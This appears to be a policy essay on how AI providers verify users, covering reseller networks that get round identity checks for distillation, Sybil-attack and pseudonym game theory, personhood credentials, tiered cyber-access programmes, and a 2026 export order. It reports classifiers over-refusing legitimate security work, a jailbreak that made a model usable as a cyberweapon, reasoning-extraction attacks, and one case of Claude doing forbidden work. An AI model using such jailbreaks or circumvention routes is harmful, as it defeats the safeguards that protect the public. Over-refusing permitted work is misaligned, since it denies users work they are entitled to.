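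Uren lists students, professors, developers and hobbyists among the resellers' customers in China. They pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because some resellers exploit free credits for new accounts and sell records of the customers' conversations to AI companies. Most of these customers are breaking Anthropic's rules on where it offers Claude, and many must know it. Anthropic is entitled to cut them off, but breaking those rules is not the same as taking part in distillation. Many probably don't know that anyone is selling their conversations.

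Companies whose access keys the resellers stole have a much stronger claim to protection. A *key* is the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from its owner. If Anthropic banned the owner, it would penalize the victim of the theft. As with the cloned phones of the 1990s, the provider can compare the account's current use with its past use. It can then cancel the key, issue a new one and leave the account open.

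Resale of transcripts also limits what any ban can achieve. According to Anthropic, data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so SenseTime needed no Claude accounts of its own for that part of its training data.

### Why one actor can pose as many

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, published in 2002, gives a general reason why false identities are hard to stop. Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, studied networks of computers that have no central operator. Such networks often give the same data or task to several participants, so that one dishonest participant can't do much damage. If that participant can pose as most of the others, this protection fails.

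Participants could test whether two identities belong to different computers by giving each one a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. But someone with ten times the computing power can solve ten puzzles in that minute and pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, one machine can solve them in turn and pass as any number of participants. The check works only if everyone has roughly equal resources and all the tests happen at the same time, which Douceur considered unrealistic for a large network. Without those conditions, only a trusted authority that vouches for identities can rule out the attack.

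An AI provider is a central authority over its own accounts, but it still has to find out who is behind them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way for an authority to ensure that each participant has only one identity. Providers use phone numbers, payment cards and identity checks as evidence of identity, and the resale market supplies all three. Uren reports that when forged documents fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. The provider then knows who opened the account but not who uses it.

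### Newcomers who pay their dues

A provider that can't stop people from returning under new names can make a new name less valuable. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows how this disadvantages honest newcomers.

The lecture slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* summarise their game. Players meet in random pairs each period and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of new players arrive. Everyone can see how each name has behaved, but players can return under new names, and nobody can tell a returning cheat from a newcomer.

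If everyone trusted newcomers, players would always gain by cheating. A player could take 2 points instead of 1, change names and have the same prospects as before. Friedman and Resnick show that a convention they call paying dues can prevent this. In a simple version, established players cheat newcomers for one period, and the newcomers cooperate anyway. After that, the newcomers count as established too.

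Suppose α is 10%. A player who cheats an established partner gains 1 extra point now, but has to spend the next period as a newcomer. Newcomers expect to lose 0.8 points on average, because they lose 1 point against the 90% of players who are established and gain 1 against fellow newcomers. Established players expect to gain 1.1. The cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so the expected cost of starting again is

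(1 − α) × (2 − α) = 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 points

which is more than the 1 point that cheating gained. The same calculation gives newcomers a reason to pay their dues. A newcomer who refuses saves 1 point, but then has to start again.

The dues are wasteful. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the two get 1 point between them instead of 2. With α at 10%, 18% of all meetings pair an established player with a newcomer, so the players as a whole lose 9% of what full cooperation would give them. Established players come out slightly ahead, and newcomers bear the whole loss. If established players cheated newcomers only 59% of the time, that would still deter cheats and would cut the loss to about 5%. The loss could not go much lower, because a player who takes a new name has to lose at least as much as one act of cheating gains.

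Players could avoid this waste by trusting every newcomer and threatening to all stop cooperating for good if anybody cheated, but only if nobody ever cheated by accident. In a population of 10,000 where each player cheats by accident once in 1,000 periods, there would be about ten accidents per period, and cooperation would collapse almost immediately. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues does.

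How much this matters depends on how many people are new. With α at 1%, the simple version of the dues wastes only about 1% of the possible points. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) similarly found in *Free-Riding and Whitewashing in Peer-to-Peer Systems* that penalising all newcomers to file-sharing networks did serious damage only when turnover was high. AI services have grown quickly, so a large share of their honest users may be new. *The Evolution of Cooperation Under Cheap Pseudonyms* examines players who copy successful strategies. It finds that selective cooperators can defeat players who keep changing names only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which makes everyone worse off on average.

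### Who pays for the tighter checks

After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because false accounts exploited these routes most often. The extra work fell on students, researchers and founders who were applying for the first time. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions or earlier messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers make such changes to get the model to reveal that reasoning, but some honest developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, and those with new accounts have to find another way.

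Concentrating the checks on the most abused routes is still much better than checking everyone. Suppose a check catches 80% of false applications and wrongly rejects 2% of honest ones. If 30% of start-up applications are false, then for every 1,000 applications the check stops 240 false ones and rejects 14 honest ones. If only one application in 1,000 is false, as might be true of ordinary accounts, the check rejects about 25 honest applications for each false one it stops.

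A check can burden an honest applicant more than a reseller. A reseller can learn the procedure once and reuse that knowledge for 20,000 accounts, while a student has to work it out for a single account. The student also gets little direct benefit. Google, quoted by The Hacker News, said that distillation attacks do not typically put average users at risk, and that the risk falls mainly on AI developers. Anthropic argues that distilled models lack its safeguards and could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. If so, the checks protect the public as well as Anthropic's business, which makes it more reasonable to ask newcomers to accept some of the burden.

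Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee. If a new name costs more than a cheater can gain, established players can trust newcomers from the start instead of treating them badly until they have earned trust. However, the fee keeps out people who would gain little from joining. In an AI service, light users would also pay the most per question. A $10 fee adds 50 cents per question for someone who asks 20 questions and leaves, but it would have added less than a cent per exchange to Alibaba's spring campaign. A fee high enough to deter Alibaba would exclude many students.

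### Proving personhood without giving a name

The other remedy Friedman and Resnick discuss is a free pseudonym that its holder can't replace. Each person gets one per community, and encryption prevents the issuer from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Newcomers no longer need to pay dues, because a clean record means the person has never cheated in that community. More recent proposals for *personhood credentials* apply the same idea to online services in general, partly because AI has made it easier to run false accounts that seem human.

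One possible design works as follows. A person visits an issuer, such as a government office, which confirms that they are real and have not received a credential before. The person's phone creates a secret number and sends it to the issuer in disguised form, and the issuer signs it without seeing the number itself. When the person later opens an account, the phone computes

account code = H(secret number, name of the service)

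where H is a hash function that nobody can run backwards. The phone then gives the service a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the code comes from a properly signed secret without revealing the secret. The same person always produces the same code at one service, so a ban lasts. The codes for different services look unrelated, so companies can't combine them to follow someone around the internet.

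This would be better than asking everyone for a passport. It would also make account networks more expensive, because a network could never reuse the person behind a banned account with the same provider. But people can sell or lend their credentials. Paying 25,000 people $20 each would cost $500,000, or less than two cents for each exchange in Alibaba's spring campaign. The resellers' agents already recruit people for in-person checks, so they could do this with little change. The provider would still have to detect the network's accounts and ban them quickly enough to make constant recruitment unaffordable.

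As with document checks, someone banned by mistake would struggle to return and would depend entirely on the appeal. To replace credentials on lost phones without giving anyone a second identity, the issuer would have to keep a record of each person who had received a credential, such as a document number or a scan of the face or eyes. People who lack documents, or who don't trust the issuer with such a record, would be left out. Several competing issuers would help them, but unless the issuers compared records, one person could get a credential from each.

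Personhood credentials also do not suit customers that are organisations. A company may need one API account for thousands of end users, and a credential would confirm only that a real person had opened it. A reseller with one valid credential could still serve a dozen strangers through the same account.

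## Verified access for security researchers

A personhood credential would show an AI provider that a customer is a real person, but not what that person does for a living. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask for much more proof from people who want help with hacking, and they loosen safeguards for customers who can show that they do security work. This is per-user adaptation in the customer's favour, and the companies offer it largely because their default classifiers block so much legitimate work.

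### Why the text of a request can't settle it

Attacking computer systems is an ordinary part of security work. In a *penetration test*, a tester attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points. A *red team* imitates a real attacker more closely. Penetration testers and red teams both write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw, partly to prove that the flaw matters.

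Criminals need the same programs as security researchers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer may send this request to fix the code, or an attacker may send it to break into a system that runs the code. To tell them apart, the provider needs evidence beyond the text, most obviously the sender's identity.

How much identity helps depends on who can pass the check:

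odds of malice among approved users = odds before the check × (share of attackers who pass / share of defenders who pass)

Suppose 10% of the people who want exploit code are malicious (odds of 1 to 9). This figure and the pass rates below are invented.

| Check | Attackers who pass | Defenders who pass | Malicious share of approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 90% | 0.6% |
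| Ordinary, but attackers can rent identities | 50% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Demanding | 2% | 40% | 0.6% |

The demanding check turns away 60% of defenders. It admits fewer attackers in total than the ordinary check, but the people it approves are hardly more trustworthy. Extra paperwork helps most when it is much harder for attackers to produce than for defenders.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

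OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Codex users who had been flagged could regain access to that model by verifying their identity. In April, OpenAI announced it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

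In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who deserved access. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and instructions for using it, but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only selected defenders could use, built the attack and tested it on a local copy.

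In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red covers advanced testing and research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced help, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%.

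Blue made so little difference because it removed only the classifiers around the model, and OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse these requests. The test consisted of advanced tasks, so it provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with the defensive work it is meant for.

The current rules, on OpenAI's help page, give Blue users less on newer models.

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
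|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
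| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The August announcement said approved individuals could have either tier. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. A Blue user who has provided a passport and passed every check gets the same answers from GPT-6.2 Astra as an unverified user. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue users of Astra.

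Unverified users keep the general models with their standard safeguards, which OpenAI considers suitable for reviewing code, planning for likely threats and fixing flaws. Approved users get the same safeguards until they switch Daybreak on.

### Identity checks and hardware keys

According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must be at least 18, show government identification and pass further identity checks. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the device. Persona, an identity verification company, carries out the process.

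In September 2026 OpenAI began requiring individual members to use a *hardware security key*, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone and holds a secret that nobody can copy. A thief who has tricked the owner out of a password still can't log in without the device. This protection matters more for these accounts than for ordinary ones because a thief would also get their looser safeguards. Existing members had until 1 October to comply, and those who missed the deadline went back to standard access.

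A login secret stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't satisfy the rule, and OpenAI rejects two models of key by name. Members who lose all their keys and other sign-in methods can use a saved recovery key, but have to wait 48 hours. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account for good, because support staff cannot bypass the protection.

Organisations go through a separate process. In May they could attest that their own login system resisted password theft, so a bank's employee may need no new device, while a freelancer has to buy one. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* lists a pair of hardware keys at $68, less than half the retail price. Yubico (2026), which makes the keys, extended the offer to ten more countries in September. None of the ten is in South Asia, South America or sub-Saharan Africa, but members can use any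 compatible key.

OpenAI has also made mistakes in the checks themselves. Its troubleshooting page says it corrected a technical fault in its verification and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised, but those members have to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Some may never have qualified, but the rest lost access because of OpenAI's error and have to do the work of getting it back. Support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

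### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided hacking requests into two categories. Approval unlocked dual-use requests, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Requests with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked even for approved users.

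On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced this with three tiers and extended the programme to its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
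| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
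| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

People on the free plan can't join, but they can still use the general models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts.

Some activities remain forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any activity the user describes as malicious. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block work that a tier allows.

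Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. The company makes an exception for organisations that already have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

On a Team plan, approval loosens the safeguards for every user, including people who have nothing to do with security. This is the opposite of collateral blocking. On larger plans, Anthropic avoids loosening safeguards for everyone by letting administrators assign access to particular roles or workspaces.

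An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. In July, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered an appeal form. On the current page, it mentions only reapplying, which is quick but may not help someone with no better evidence to submit.

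### A bank, a new firm and a lone researcher

A large bank's red team would apply for Red Team Access. It has to prove that the bank has a security programme, and the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report is enough. It gives the team's name, leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It also needs evidence of skill, such as testers' certificates, a conference talk or a redacted test report. If the bank operates critical infrastructure, the team adds the bank's listing in the sector's registry.

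The bank must also attest to security controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices, nearly all of which most large banks probably have already. The main risk is that the bank later exceeds the limit of 75 users by mistake. Administrators count towards the limit, and one user too many cuts off access for every workspace until the number comes down.

The bank might want Specialized Access to test the systems that move money between banks. To qualify, the team has to show that it has permission to test them and that it needs to do things the Red Team tier does not allow. Operating such systems isn't enough. Anthropic reviews the application together with the US government.

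Now take two testers who started their own firm three months ago. A testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
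- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The new firm fails the first requirement, however skilled its founders are, and has to wait nine months to apply. It can apply much sooner if it earns a CVE credit for finding a flaw, but a credit earned under a founder's own name before the firm existed would not count. Meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

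Approval would also cover only the firm's own systems at first. The firm tests other people's systems, so it needs a second approval, which takes about another week, to offer a *managed service*, in which its staff use Claude and the client sees only finished results. In the meantime it could apply for Defense Access, but that tier does not cover penetration tests.

The firm could apply to OpenAI for Red as a business. OpenAI lists the kinds of information it may request, but does not specify a minimum age or a set of certificates. This is more flexible than Anthropic's list, but the founders can't tell in advance whether they would qualify.

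An unaffiliated researcher can get at most Defense Access from Anthropic and Blue from OpenAI. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes applying from a private account in September, after a classifier interrupted a session with no obvious offensive purpose. The application was fairly simple and required photo identification, a short form about the work, and links to public evidence, including van de Meer's own blog. Van de Meer supports the restriction and would have worried more without it.

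But the October revision seems to have narrowed what a lone researcher can do. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a small company in early September, lists basic penetration testing and red teaming among the activities the approval unlocked. Individuals could apply for the same access then, but those activities now belong to a tier that is closed to them. Existing members keep their old terms on the models they already used, so the change affects newcomers and anyone who wants the newer models. Lone researchers can still look for flaws through *bug bounty* programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reports, because Defense Access covers that work.

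### Published rules and their probable effects

The barriers in the left-hand column come from the companies' published rules. The effects in the right-hand column are inferences, because the help pages give no approval or failure rates for any group or country.

| Published rule | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic accepts only an original, unexpired government photo ID, and no digital IDs or temporary paper documents | Some refugees, and people waiting for a replacement document, can't verify |
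| Applicants may need to take a live selfie with a phone | People whose faces the software matches poorly fail more often |
| OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region | Defenders elsewhere keep standard safeguards while attackers can still target them |
| Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers | Skilled people without an employer lose access to the most useful models |
| A small testing firm without a strong credential must be a year old | New firms compete with older ones that have better tools |

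Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the source of its document rules, says most failures disappear when the applicant retakes the photo in better light or uses a different document. Whether retries help everyone depends on what causes the failures. Suppose a selfie check wrongly rejects 1% of the photos from one group and 3% from another, and each person gets three attempts. If the errors are independent, only about one person in a million in the first group fails all three, and 27 in a million in the second. But if the software consistently misreads certain faces, the same people will fail every time, and close to 1% of the first group and 3% of the second will stay locked out. They can ask Anthropic to look at their case, and a human reviewer then decides the outcome.

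Access can also depend on a country's laws. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. It says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". These concerns are reasonable because a government could force an honest firm to hand over its access, but the firm can't remove that risk by providing better evidence about itself.

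### What defenders gain

A single rule for everyone would either deny exploit code to defenders or give it to criminals. If a provider verifies security researchers, it can give them the help they need and still keep its default classifiers strict. This should also reduce the pressure to loosen safeguards for everybody.

The benefit of verified access can be large. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of Chrome's protective barriers. OpenAI reported both to Google, which has fixed the more serious one. A security firm with early access said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to finish after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that statement for its announcement, so it is weak evidence about typical users. GPT-5.6-Cyber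 did worse than the general model in one of OpenAI's tests, which measured how well models find and report flaws.

Verification also gives the provider someone to hold responsible. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the rules that require banks to know their customers. A bank identifies each customer, learns what normal activity looks like and examines risky customers more closely. An AI provider that does the same can give investigators a name after an attack, and its bans are harder to evade. Helton, who does red team work, thinks it is unclear whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or protect itself from lawsuits, though it could easily be both.

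### Privacy costs

Applicants give up privacy twice, once when they prove who they are and again every time they use the model.

Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but does not train its models on them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users still worried about how the companies would store and use their data. OpenAI also uses Persona, so one company may hold images of the passports and faces of many of the people who defend computer networks. That collection would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, and people cannot change their faces after a leak.

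The retained conversations may be even more sensitive, because a tester's requests can describe unfixed holes in a client's network. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without filters. The tester can agree to this, but the client also bears the risk and may not know about it. Storing the data in the customer's own cloud would reduce the risk, and large organisations will probably find this easiest to arrange.

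### The advantage of established firms

Annual reports, accreditations and client references are good evidence that a firm is genuine, but older firms also collect them in the normal course of business. If the best models make testers much faster, firms that get access early will win more contracts and so gather more of the evidence that Anthropic asks for.

OpenAI's current rules also leave room for judgement, despite what it promised in April. OpenAI considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a company that protects millions of customers can show much more easily than a student.

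Both companies have offered money to defenders with fewer resources. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These programmes should help a small hospital or a volunteer project that can't afford the tools, but they don't help the two-person firm held back by its registration date.

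### Stolen and rented identities

Hardware keys make it much harder to steal a verified account. Yubico, which profits from the requirement to use them, argues that they disrupt the trade in compromised accounts. The argument is sound for stolen accounts, but a key doesn't stop its owner from renting out the account, since the owner can plug in the key and pass on other people's requests.

The resellers who supply false Claude accounts already recruit real people to pass identity checks. Accounts with verified security access would sell for a higher price, and a rented one would look much like an honest tester's because both send alarming requests all day. If a rented account is used in an attack, the person named on file could be held accountable, even though they may have known nothing about the attack and had only needed the money or had their documents stolen.

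The best argument for Anthropic's longer list is that evidence of skill and past work is harder to rent than a passport. Helton got approval within days in April and did not consider the check very robust. Claude then also did a kind of work that the programme forbade. Anthropic has since tightened its requirements for offensive work, so Helton's experience may no longer be typical.

Another approach depends less on knowing who the user is. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs the powerful model on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never gives the model instructions, so nobody can steer it towards an attack. An attacker who obtained someone else's code could still learn from the list, but would have to write the exploit without the model's help. The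 scanner suits companies that want their software repaired, but is no use to penetration testers, who must show that an attack works.

### Biology

Anthropic's programme changes only its cybersecurity safeguards. A company with Specialized Access still faces the same biology classifiers as everyone else, so the approval does not help its toxicologists.

A similar programme for biology would face the same basic problem, though checking applicants might be easier in some respects. Most work with dangerous pathogens is done in laboratories that already answer to safety committees or regulators. Giving access only to organisations would therefore exclude fewer honest people than it does in security, where many good researchers work alone.

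Approving the wrong person could do far more harm in biology than in software security, because a software company can often fix a flaw within days of an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. A provider would therefore have good reason to approve named scientists and particular biology projects instead of whole organisations, even though this would mean more paperwork and longer waits for honest researchers.

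## The June 2026 order to exclude foreign nationals

OpenAI and Anthropic check who security researchers are to give them more help. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### From the order to the return

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign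 employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

| Date | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5: the general public. Mythos 5: vetted partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick sent the order and Anthropic shut both models down | Nobody |
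| 26 June | Lutnick exempted a list of organisations for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5: nobody |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the controls on both models | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Fable 5: users worldwide. Mythos 5: approved partners |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the June 26 exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. A Canadian at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, while most Americans could use neither model, even though the order had never barred them. In effect, the government had replaced a nationality test with a list of trusted organisations, which Lutnick reserved the right to change at any time. Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier before Fable 5 returned.

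### How a reply to a user in California could be an export

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law can treat this as an export to India. Lawyers call it a *deemed export*. The destination is the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and that the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential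 to national security. The other applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used these powers to cover all foreign nationals.

Many lawyers doubted that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

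The government could reply that access lets users distil the model, which gradually gives the technology away. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack tool. This is more plausible, but it supports blocking only those answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model.

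The order had a firmer legal basis for any foreign employees at Anthropic who worked directly with the weights, but Rozenshtein warned that excluding them could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June. The company employed Canadians who worked from Canada, according to TechSpot. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent.

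### What the two sides disagreed about

Lutnick's letter did not describe a specific threat. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak that could make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the best case for acting quickly: if officials think foreigners can unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

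Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of it. Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to find several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that exploited one. In Anthropic's later tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 model produced the same exploit. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of the export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

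Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this technique added little danger. They don't show whether the company handled Amazon's warning well, and outsiders have only the two sides' accounts of that.

Nationality was a poor test whether the jailbreak was dangerous or harmless. If it was dangerous, American criminals could use it as easily as foreign ones, and the order did not restrict Americans. If it was harmless, there was no reason to exclude a programmer in Britain. The most likely explanation for the test is that export law gave the Commerce Department a fast way to restrict foreigners but no similar power over Americans using a product at home.

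### Foreign users and their employers

Foreign businesses learned that they could lose a model overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, called this the worst fear of people who study the politics of technology. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls.

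*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports several reactions to the order's use of nationality to decide whom to exclude. Dean Ball found it "cartoonish" that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep a model from Britain. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic and thought it had invited the order by describing its own product as a weapon.

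Employers had a further problem, because US immigration law forbids most of them to discriminate by citizenship in hiring and firing. This law protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. The export rules are fairly compatible with it on paper, because their definition of a "foreign person" excludes the same groups. An employer could therefore withhold Fable 5 from an engineer on a temporary work visa without breaking the citizenship rule, though a separate law against discrimination by national origin would still apply.

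Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national", which in ordinary English includes permanent residents and refugees. A manager who had read only that statement might have excluded a refugee whom Lutnick's letter did not cover. Employers might also have been tempted to hire only citizens for jobs that involved using the model, which would generally be illegal. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during its export checks.

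Temporary visa holders had the weakest position. An engineer who can't use the best coding tool is worth less to an employer, and the citizenship rule would not have protected the job of an engineer on a temporary visa.

### What it would have taken to exclude only foreigners

To keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or protected immigration status from every user. A US internet address would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners inside the country. Most driving licences would not have been enough either, because foreigners on visas can get them.

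Suppose a million people in the United States use the model, of whom 950,000 are citizens and 50,000 are foreign persons. If Anthropic accepted only US passports, and half of the citizens had none, it would shut out 475,000 citizens to exclude 50,000 foreign persons. It could also accept birth certificates, but these have no photograph, so it would have to check that each one belonged to the person who sent it.

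Checking the nationality of people who used the models through business customers would have been even harder. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, directly or through other software. A sales tool might send requests to Fable 5 without its users knowing, and an automated agent might do so on behalf of someone in another country. An app developer would have had to check the nationality of users who had perhaps given only an email address, and Anthropic would have had to trust the result.

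The penalties also gave Anthropic good reason to shut everyone out, at least until it could build a better check. Letting in one foreigner could have broken the law, while shutting out an American broke no term of the order. A check that wrongly accepted only one in 1,000 foreign applicants would have let in 8,000 out of 8 million, each a possible violation.

### The new identity terms

During the shutdown, some people noticed that Anthropic's new privacy policy allowed it to request identity documents. They speculated that it was already building such a check and would use the documents to let US citizens back in.

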